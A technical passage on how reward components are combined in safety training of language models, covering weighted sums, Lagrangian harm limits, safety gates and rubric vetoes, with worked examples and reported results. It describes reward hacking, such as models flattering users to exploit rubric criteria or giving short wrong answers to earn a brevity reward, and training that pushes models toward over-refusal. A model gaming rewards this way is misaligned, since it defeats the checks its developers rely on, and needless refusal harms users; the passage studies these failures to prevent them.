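Adding also lets the policy learn from every component at every stage of training. Raising a response's safety score by 0.1 raises its total by 0.1 times the safety weight, whether the response is otherwise excellent or useless. With a gate, two dangerous answers that both miss the threshold get the same low reward, so training can't favour the less dangerous one. With a product, a response with zero helpfulness gets zero however safe it is. A sum can still give poor responses different rewards, which is useful early in training, when most responses are poor. However, the policy can also raise its total by improving an easy component while neglecting a hard one.

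Utility theory, which studies how to represent consistent preferences as numbers, supports adding scores only if the person choosing cares about how likely each score is on each component, and not about which scores occur together. For example, suppose one coin toss gives a response that is helpful and safe, (1, 1), on heads and one that is neither, (0, 0), on tails. A second toss gives (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. In both tosses each component has an even chance of being 1, so any weighted sum has the same average for both. If a developer is indifferent between all such pairs of gambles, an additive rule can represent their preferences, although it may have to rescale each score first.

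This condition seems reasonable for components such as correct spelling and a pleasant tone. It is doubtful for helpfulness and safety when the request is dangerous, because complete and accurate instructions do more harm than vague ones. Most developers would probably prefer the first toss, in which the unsafe response is useless. Adding the scores is easier to defend if the safety grader gives lower scores to more usable dangerous instructions, because the safety score then already includes part of this effect.

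### Which compromises a sum can reach

Whether weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front, a common objection to them, depends on whether the developer cares about single responses or averages.

Suppose a policy must choose one of three responses and always give that one. The responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two reward signals. None of them beats another on both signals, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third response, even though it is on the Pareto front.

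A policy that tosses a coin to choose between the first two responses averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third response's (0.45, 0.45) on both components. If only averages matter, the third response is no longer on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum loses nothing by not choosing it.

The same reasoning covers every case in which only averages matter. If one policy has average scores J and another has J′, a policy that follows the first with probability p and the second otherwise has average scores

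pJ + (1 − p)J′

Every point on the straight line between two reachable averages is therefore reachable too, which means that the set of reachable averages is convex. Take any Pareto-optimal average J*. No reachable average is higher than J* on every component, so the reachable averages don't overlap with the set of points that are. Both sets are convex, and a straight line (or a plane, with more components) can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The line has the equation

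w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ = constant

with the reachable averages on or below it. None of the weights can be negative, because raising that component far enough would then take a point that beats J* to the wrong side of the line. J* itself lies on the line, so no reachable average has a higher weighted sum. Every Pareto-optimal average is therefore optimal for some set of weights.

Training with those weights may still not find it. At equal weights the coin toss scores 0.5, but so do the two extreme responses and every other mix of them. At w = 0.51 the best policy always gives the first response, and at w = 0.49 it always gives the second, so no weight makes the even mix the only best policy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't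 randomise, but a problem with limits on average scores may not.

The penalty for drifting from a reference policy smooths this jump. If the reference gives each of the three responses a probability of one third and β is 0.1, equal weights produce shares of about 38, 38 and 23 per cent, and the shares shift gradually as the weights change. If β is 0.01, the third response's share falls to about 0.3 per cent.

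The convexity argument also covers all possible policies, but training searches for one by adjusting a neural network. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the problem is no longer concave once training updates the policy directly, so training may settle on a policy that isn't the best one for the chosen reward weights.

Averages are the wrong measure when each response has to be acceptable by itself, such as when people ask for dangerous instructions. A developer might prefer a partial answer that scores (0.45, 0.45) every time over a coin toss between full instructions and a refusal. No weighted sum ranks the partial answer first, but a product does.

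The problem doesn't arise in the example about keyless cars. B lies above the line between A and D, so some weights rank it first. If B's safety score were below 0.7 instead of 0.9, B would lie below that line and no weights would rank it first. A developer can check for this problem by scoring a few sample responses and seeing whether any weights rank the preferred one first.

### Setting the weights by hand

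The obvious way to set the weights is to train with several different sets and compare the results. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, autonomous-driving researchers have little intuition to guide their choice of weights, and the best weights can change with the manoeuvre. Some researchers instead infer weights from recordings of expert drivers, but this needs varied data and a lot of computation.

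People often find it easier to say which response should win than to say by how much safety should outweigh helpfulness. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method built on such rankings. Developers write rules for how responses should rank, and a fitting procedure finds weights that produce the ranking. The total reward is

R = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

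where R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the features φ are probabilities, estimated by a second language model, that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology, judges the user or complies with the request. There are 20 features for requests that the model should refuse outright, 23 for those that need a gentler refusal, such as requests for methods of self-harm, and 18 for requests that it should answer. The exchange rates can therefore differ between kinds of request, which fixed driving weights don't allow.

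To fit the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the procedure adds the following to a loss and then looks for the weights that make the total smallest:

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

A pair stops adding to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions a score of 2 and a polite refusal a score of 0.5, and the only feature is whether the response complies. The loss reaches zero when the weight on complying is −2.5, because the instructions then total −0.5, which is 1 below the refusal. But if the helpfulness model gave another set of dangerous instructions a score of 3.5, they would total 1 and beat the refusal. The fitted weights are therefore reliable only for responses like those in the data.

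The team compared three large models that differed in their safety training. Researchers who knew the policy judged the responses without seeing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Added human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Added rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

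The rule-based rewards reduced unsafe content with very little extra over-refusal. But the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns, has its own exchange rate, since it weights a percentage point of unsafe content about the same as a point of over-refusal. A developer who considers unsafe help much worse than over-refusal would choose the model trained on human labels. The evaluation was also small, with 283 requests to answer and 70 to refuse. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, an automated moderation tool passed 95.9 per cent of responses from the rule-based model and 99.0 per cent from the model trained on human labels.

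Factors other than the weights also affected the balance between safety and over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, the model became either safer or less prone to over-refusal. Replacing a small grader with a larger one also reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same. Adding the rules to a reward model that already favoured refusal cut over-refusal by 16 per cent, so a rule-based term can correct an existing bias in either direction.

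### Weighting graders by their reliability

Comparing many safety graders by hand may not appeal to a developer. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the weights from how widely each grader's scores are spread. They chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on each. They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible scores. Entropy is 0 if all of a rule's ratings are the same and 1.61 if they are split equally among five scores.

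Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people about which response was better. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule k, with entropy Hₖ, the weight

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / (exp(−H₁/τ) + … + exp(−H_R/τ))

where R is the number of rules and τ controls how strongly entropy counts. At the default value of 2, a rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5.

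Li and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. ENCORE reached 88.5 per cent, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a small network trained to choose the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one set of questions that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent. Accuracy on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones rose only from 70.4 to 72.4 per cent, so the reward model still scored the wrong response higher more than a quarter of the time. A policy trained on it could therefore refuse too many harmless requests.

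Entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability. A rule that gives every response the same rating can't tell any two responses apart, yet it gets the largest weight. A rule that uses five scores equally often gets the smallest weight, even if it always rates the better response higher. Li and colleagues prove that fitting weights to human preferences leaves a maximum-entropy rule with almost no weight. But they define such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones, so the proof covers uninformative rules, whatever their entropy.

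Part of the benefit may also come from putting the ratings on more similar scales. Ratings with high entropy often have a large spread, which gives them extra influence in a sum, and a lower weight partly offsets this. Weighting by reliability also doesn't account for importance. A noisy grader for weapons instructions could get a small weight even though mistakes there do the most harm. Improving the grader would make more sense than discounting it.

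### Setting a limit and letting the weight follow

A developer can also state how much harm is acceptable and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach from research on safe reinforcement learning to language models. Write H(π) for a policy's average helpfulness, C(π) for its average harm and d for the limit. The problem is

maximise H(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

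The standard way to solve such a problem is to form the Lagrangian, which subtracts the violation from the objective after multiplying it by a number λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = H(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy is within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals helpfulness alone. The solution is therefore the most helpful policy within the limit.

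For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so training maximises the average of

R = helpfulness − λ × harm

This is a weighted sum in which λ is the exchange rate. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), and a step of size η against that slope gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Suppose a dangerous answer counts as 1 unit of harm and any other answer counts as 0. The limit is 0.05, η is 2 and λ starts at 0.2. Answer A has a helpfulness score of 1.0 and answer B has a score of 0.6. The harm rates below are invented.

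| Stage | λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Measured harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| After one update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| After two updates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| After three updates | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 | | |

At first A earns more than B. After one update B earns more, and its lead keeps growing until measured harm falls below the limit. Then λ starts to fall, so that training doesn't penalize harm more than the limit requires. Dai and colleagues value this because too strong a penalty would make the model safer than necessary and less helpful.

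If training converges, the developer can also use the final λ to estimate how much average helpfulness would rise if the limit were raised slightly. If λ settles at 0.56, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would add about 0.0056 units.

Implementations vary in how they update λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, updates its logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλC

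Here α is the step size, C is a moving average of the cost, and the cost limit is zero. The update keeps λ positive, but it changes λ by roughly αλ²C, which is 10,000 times smaller at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 1. If the model became harmful again after a long safe stretch, the penalty could therefore be slow to return. *Safe RLHF-V* also divides the loss by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't make the updates larger. At λ = 4, helpfulness gets 20 per cent of the weight and harm gets 80.

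### Why the limit doesn't bound each response

Dai and colleagues initially wanted to require every response to every prompt to be harmless. They limited average harm instead because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe. This limit still allows some dangerous answers, and once average harm is below it, λ falls, which reduces the penalty on those answers.

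The limit can be much looser when harm scores vary in size. The cost model in Safe RLHF gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Suppose each harmful response scores 1 and each harmless one scores −2. A policy that is harmful two thirds of the time then meets a limit of 0, because its average cost is 0. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable constant that tightens the limit, but a limit on the average can't cap individual responses. Counting negative costs as zero before averaging would stop very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, though it would still allow some harmful responses if the limit were above zero.

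Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. If nine prompts in ten lead to no harm, an overall limit of 0.05 allows harm in half of the responses to the rest. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of prompt, with its own λ.

A limit also needs a meaningful zero point, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't have. Dai and colleagues therefore asked people to label each response as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero. On test data, the model classified 95.6 per cent of responses correctly in the first round of training and about 85 per cent in each of the next two. Because of these errors, a policy whose scores are within the limit can still cause more harm than the limit is meant to allow.

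### How adjusted weights compare with fixed ones

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements can't all be attributed to the adjustable weight, because each round used new human judgements, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

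They tested the weight more directly by comparing the method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the original. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but they improved the model less than adjusting λ did.

This is surprising given the convexity argument, because a λ that has settled is a fixed weight. The seven weights may have been too far apart, with none between 2 and 5. The course of training may also matter, since Moskovitz and colleagues point out that fixing the weights at their ideal values from the start doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right policy. One reason appears in the coin-toss example, where every mix of the two extreme responses scores the same at the ideal weight.

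Their own experiments used limits to prevent reward hacking. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Raising either reward improved the text only up to a point, after which a separate measure of quality fell. They set a limit for each reward near that point and let the weights adjust. In one method, a weight could become negative to push a score back down.

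Over five random seeds, two of the constrained methods gave better text than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs. One of these methods was also more stable than the fixed weights when both were trained for three times as long. A third method, which kept maximising both rewards under an upper limit, did less well. Setting the limits 10 per cent too high or too low also hurt performance, and the developer still had to run experiments to find them. The quality measure was an average of automatic text metrics, so these results don't show that people would prefer the text.

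Changing the policy and its weights at the same time can make training unstable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF for this and for being more complex than ordinary training. Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the weights with a smooth function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented one of these methods and found that the smooth function kept the weights high for too long after the policy had met its limit. It clipped the weights to between −1 and 1 instead.

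Developers release the final policy, but Moskovitz and colleagues note that standard theoretical guarantees cover only the average of all the policies and weights seen during training, and that the final policy may keep swinging around the solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a different update rule to make the final policy itself converge.

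*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the usual roles by maximising safety and setting a minimum for average helpfulness. This could guard against over-refusal, since a policy that refused everything would probably miss the minimum. In the experiment, the policy chose between two ready-made responses to each prompt. Over 74,000 training examples, average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the required −0.647, and average safety rose from −1.900 to −1.603. The policy met the minimum on 7,000 test examples. All these scores came from learned reward models, and choosing between two finished responses is much easier than writing one.

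The same study gives a formula for a weight's effect. With a penalty β for drifting from the reference policy, the average of a reward component with a limited range rises with its weight at a rate equal to the component's variance among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β is 0.3, raising the weight by 0.1 raises average helpfulness by about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain would be a hundred times smaller. A developer who finds that a higher safety weight has little effect should check whether the policy ever produces safer alternatives.

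Other recent work changes the limit or the stage at which it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average harm with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method balances helpfulness against harm while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which avoids the instability of an adjustable weight but requires the developer to choose a large enough penalty in advance.

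## Safety gates that override every other score

Unlike a limit on average harm, a safety gate applies to each response by itself:

R = L if s < τ

R = f(r₁, …, rₖ) if s ≥ τ

Here s is the safety score, τ the threshold and L the fixed low reward for failing. In the simplest case f, the rule for responses that pass, is helpfulness alone. With L at −1, the four answers about keyless cars get these rewards:

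| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, τ = 0.7 | Reward, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (step-by-step instructions) | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B (general explanation) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1 |
| C (bare refusal) | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (refusal with useful advice) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.7, B gets the highest reward. At 0.95, only C and D pass, and D gets the highest reward. A gets −1 at both thresholds, and would still get −1 if its helpfulness score were 100. But if the model hasn't yet learned to write answers like D, the only answer that passes at 0.95 is C, the bare refusal, so training will teach the model to refuse.

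The developer has to choose the gate's threshold, the score given to responses that fail it, and the rule for scoring responses that pass. All three choices affect over-refusal as well as unsafe help.

### How low the failing reward should be

A very low L seems the cautious choice. Under the closed-form optimum with β at 0.1, lowering L from 0 to −1 divides the odds of A against B by exp(10), or about 22,000. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and there a very low L has a side effect. These are the advantages of the four answers at a threshold of 0.7:

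| Answer | L = 0 | L = −1 | L = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.06 | −1.64 | −1.73 |
| B | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| C | −0.86 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With L at 0, training discourages the bare refusal almost as strongly as the dangerous answer. With L at −5, it reinforces the bare refusal about two thirds as strongly as the helpful explanation, because the large penalty makes the differences among the passing answers comparatively small. As L falls further, the advantages of all three passing answers approach 0.58.

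GRPO doesn't need a large penalty to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains three dangerous answers and one bare refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 even when L is 0 and the refusal's reward is only 0.05. An L slightly below the lowest passing reward is often enough. The size of L matters much more if the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

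Rules with several failing values can put them in the wrong order. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a model commits to a plan and then answers, and the main part of its reward depends on both:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to stop the model from earning full reward for a safe answer that doesn't follow from a correct plan. But when the plan is wrong, a safe answer gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 an unsafe answer gets. The full reward adds separate terms for safety, leaks, planning, usefulness and format, so the safe answer scores higher overall only if those terms favour it by more than 0.5.

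### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta used a variant of the gate in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which both score responses from 0 to 1. Meta also tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The combined reward is

R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

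R = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold missed 45 per cent of all the unsafe responses. The tags partly make up for this, because the reward on a tagged prompt is always the safety score alone.

Below the threshold, Llama 2's rule uses the safety score itself as the reward instead of a constant, so training can still favour the less dangerous of two bad answers. Meta then passed the combined reward through the logit function, ln(R/(1 − R)), which strengthens this effect by stretching the differences near 0 and 1 while keeping the rewards in the same order. Raising a safety score from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.4 to the result, while raising a helpfulness score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4.

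Applying the rule to the four answers exposes two weaknesses.

| Answer | Tagged prompt | Untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.4 |

On a tagged prompt, the bare refusal ties with the refusal that offers useful advice, because helpfulness no longer counts. On an untagged prompt, the dangerous answer beats the bare refusal, because a failing response can keep a reward of up to 0.15 and a safe but useless response can earn less than that. A developer can fix the untagged case, and still grade failing responses by safety, by placing every failing reward below every passing one. For example, a failing response could get its safety score minus 1, and a passing response could get its helpfulness score. Response A, with a safety score of 0.1, would then get −0.9, and an answer with a safety score of 0.6 would get −0.4.

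Tags can also protect against over-refusal if the rule for harmless prompts requires the model to do the task. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in agents that use tools, adapts a rule of this kind as a baseline. It multiplies a reward for completion by pass-or-fail conditions that depend on the prompt:

- On a benign prompt, the agent must use a tool.
- On a sensitive prompt, it must use a tool, and every tool it uses must be on a safe list.
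- On a harmful prompt, it must refuse and use no tool.

An agent that refuses a benign request without making a tool call gets no reward. But the rule depends on correct labels. If someone labels a benign prompt as harmful, training rewards the agent for refusing it.

### Just above the threshold

If f is helpfulness alone, an answer with a safety score of 0.71 gets the same reward as an equally helpful one with a score of 0.99. On dual-use questions, extra detail often makes an answer both more helpful and less safe. The highest reward then goes to an answer with so much detail that its safety score is barely above the threshold.

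Grader errors do the most damage at a safety gate. Suppose the grader's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the threshold is 0.7. A response whose true safety is 0.5 almost never passes, but one at 0.65 passes about 16 per cent of the time. Random errors also fail safe answers. An answer with a true safety of 0.75 fails about 16 per cent of the time, and if its helpfulness is 0.7, its average reward is 0.43 when L, the reward for failing, is −1. With L at −5, the average falls to −0.20, below the 0.05 for a bare refusal. A noisy grader combined with a harsh penalty can therefore train a model to refuse questions it could have answered safely. Systematic errors are worse for safety, because a model can learn to give a kind of dangerous answer that the grader passes every time.

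A developer can reward safety above the threshold by including the safety score in f. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.7, B scores 1.5, D 1.4 and C 1.05. Greater helpfulness can then make up for lower safety again, but only among responses that pass the gate.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared graded and thresholded rewards from the same safety judge, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the graded reward was 1 minus this probability. The thresholded reward was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a response with a 49 per cent chance of harm scored the same as one with a 1 per cent chance. A second automated judge then estimated how many harmful responses the first had confidently passed as safe. With the graded reward, this number fell in all 11 runs, although the change was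 too small to be statistically clear in four. With the thresholded reward, it rose in both runs, which used the same Llama model. The result favours graded scores, but it concerns responses the first judge was confident about, so it doesn't show that policies gather at the threshold.

### When every response fails

Under a gate with a constant L, a group in which every response fails teaches the policy nothing, because all the rewards are equal. If each response passes with probability p, all n responses in a group fail with probability

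(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.05, this happens in 66 per cent of groups of eight and 4 per cent of groups of 64. Training is therefore least likely to improve the model on the prompts where it is most dangerous.

The lack of a signal has one benefit when every answer is dangerous. It prevents a small formatting reward from determining which answer training reinforces, which can happen with a weighted sum. The graded alternative, s − 1 below the threshold, gives training a direction, but in a group of dangerous answers it reinforces the least dangerous one.

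Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *MACO-RL* with rewards for completing tasks. They trained agents on software features with a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. In a first screening with eight attempts at each task, about 83 per cent of the tasks had no successes. For office tasks, they set the reward to 1 if the task score was 0.70 or more and to the score itself otherwise. This partial credit let the agents learn from groups in which no attempt reached the threshold.

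For the software tasks, they limited the share of attempts spent on unsolved tasks and favoured tasks that the model sometimes solved. After 25 steps, the model passed 42.9 per cent of tests, against 39.8 per cent with uniform sampling. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Safety training developers could choose prompts similarly, or first train the model on examples of safe answers so that some of its samples pass the gate.

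Responses are more likely to fail a gate that has many conditions. If a model meets each of ten independent conditions 95 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of its responses pass. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department in which AI agents look up records, order treatment and arrange transfers. An agent's reward is the share of criteria it meets, or 0 if it misses any safety-critical criterion. The 195 tasks have 2,255 criteria in total, 515 of them safety-critical.

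Dent tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without training either. They missed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5 and 34.0 per cent of attempts, respectively, and often scored 0 despite meeting 10 of 11 criteria. On 21 of the 33 tasks with many steps, neither model met every criterion in any of its three attempts. In these tasks the models typically met about half of the criteria but almost never passed the gate. A score of 0 is defensible as a judgement of a patient's care, but it gives a training algorithm very little information.

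Another reason Dent considers the reward unready for training is that it could favour inaction. Many criteria prohibit an action, such as ordering a blood thinner for a patient whose aorta may be torn. In a small pilot, agents met these criteria 92.9 per cent of the time, but an agent that does nothing meets all of them. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and the only safety-critical ones are four prohibitions. An idle agent scores 0.4, while an agent that meets nine criteria but breaks one prohibition scores 0. If some necessary actions were also safety-critical, the idle agent would score 0 too.

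The judging model was also unreliable. When Dent rechecked 44 of the criteria against the log of the agents' actions, the model's verdicts matched the log 76 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches were passes that the model justified by citing actions the agent never took. A false pass like this on a safety-critical criterion can let an unsafe response through the gate.

### Vetoes in checklists

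Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a checklist that a judging model applies item by item. Rubrics often label some items as indispensable, but the formula that combines the scores has to enforce this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs the model that writes its checklists to mark critical facts and safety checks as "Essential", and states that omitting one invalidates the response. Yet the method's itemised reward is a weighted sum, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. A response can therefore miss an essential item and still earn points for the rest.

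A veto enforces the label. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by a set of pass-or-fail scores:

R = rubric reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

Each s is 1 if the response meets a critical criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. This is a gate written as a product, with L = 0. A vetoed answer therefore gets the same reward as one that meets every critical criterion but earns no rubric points.

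Like the vetoes in CARE, the veto in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) targets reward hacking. In early training runs, the model learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined the responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter for two recurring tricks, praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. A flagged response gets no reward, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but give no figures for the effect. Flattery is also much easier to detect than danger, so the veto's success against flattery doesn't carry over directly to safety.

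A veto may also cover only part of the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric. If the veto doesn't also cancel the method's separate format reward, format alone will determine the advantages in a group where every response has a confirmed violation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most direct evidence that enforcing critical criteria changes what a model learns. It compares two rewards for training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The usual reward added up the criteria that each answer met. The alternative, ProRubric, sorted the same criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group counted only if the answer met all of its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying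 urgent care. A judging model then scored how much of a detailed checklist the answers covered and how appropriate they were by doctor-written criteria not used in training.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum made the model's answers four times as long. They mentioned more items and often made the important one hard to find. ProRubric recovered about 38 per cent of the resulting loss in appropriateness, which still left it well below its starting point. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses recovered a third, and asking the judge for one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging criteria together, and the failure clauses may have added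 little on this measure.

The groups' scores are still added together, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But deleting the most important advice lowered ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points on average, and merely naming another relevant item raised it by 2.2. A developer who regards a criterion as non-negotiable should let failure on it override the whole reward.

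### An ablation with two limits

Paunova (2025), in *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models*, compared a weighted sum with a rule that includes a gate. (She also wrote the survey that lists the four families.) Four reward models score each response for correctness, structure, format and a "meta" component that covers safety, tone and suitability for the audience. The rule is

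R = −5 if meta < 0.7

R = (w₁ × correctness + w₂ × structure) × (0.8 + 0.2 × w₃ × format) otherwise

Paunova describes format as a factor between 0.8 and 1, so that bad formatting lowers the score by at most 20 per cent. But the weights add up to 1. If the four weights are equal, at 0.25 each, and the format score is between 0 and 1, the factor only ranges from 0.8 to 0.85.

The gate has more serious problems. Because the meta component mixes safety with tone, a harmless answer in the wrong tone for a schoolchild could get −5. Paunova trained the component on comparisons between responses, which leave its zero point arbitrary. The paper describes no step that puts the scores on a fixed scale, so the threshold of 0.7 has no clear meaning. Above the threshold, the meta score no longer affects the reward, so a response gets no credit for being safer.

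In the ablation, which adds one part of the method at a time, the weighted sum of the four components reached 58.7 per cent on IFEval, and the rule with the gate reached 64.3 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives 68.2 per cent for the weighted sum, which is higher than the gate's result in the ablation. That figure may come from the complete method, which also predicts weights for each prompt and detects conflicting instructions. The complete method reached 73.8 per cent with the gate, so the gain would be 5.6 points in both cases. Paunova doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the size and even the direction of the gate's effect are uncertain.

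Another limit is that none of the paper's tests measures unsafe help or over-refusal. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length, and the other tests cover mathematics, coding and general conversation. The paper also adds the gate and the format factor in the same step, so the format factor could account for the whole gain.

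## Paying secondary rewards only when the main one is earned

Conditional rewards work like safety gates but apply to ordinary goals, for example by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. Developers adopted them because training on a plain sum of the rewards can raise the secondary score while the main one collapses.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. One test problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model reasoned for 205 tokens and gave the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it wrote 8 tokens and answered 1. Both graders worked as intended, and short correct solutions exist, but the model could earn the brevity reward with any short guess, without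 solving the problem.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model in which the policy chooses among three actions for one prompt. The first action earns nothing. The second, a shortcut, always earns the secondary reward and happens to earn the main one with probability η. The third, a genuine attempt, earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing.

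| Outcome | Combined reward | Shortcut | Genuine attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | f(1,1) | η | η |
| Main only | f(1,0) | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Secondary only | f(0,1) | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | f(0,0) | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Multiplying each reward by its probability gives the averages:

shortcut: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)

attempt: η f(1,1) + (1 − η)ρ f(1,0) + (1 − η)(1 − ρ) f(0,0)

A symmetric rule, such as a sum with equal weights, treats the components alike, so f(0,1) = f(1,0). Subtracting the second line from the first then leaves

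gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

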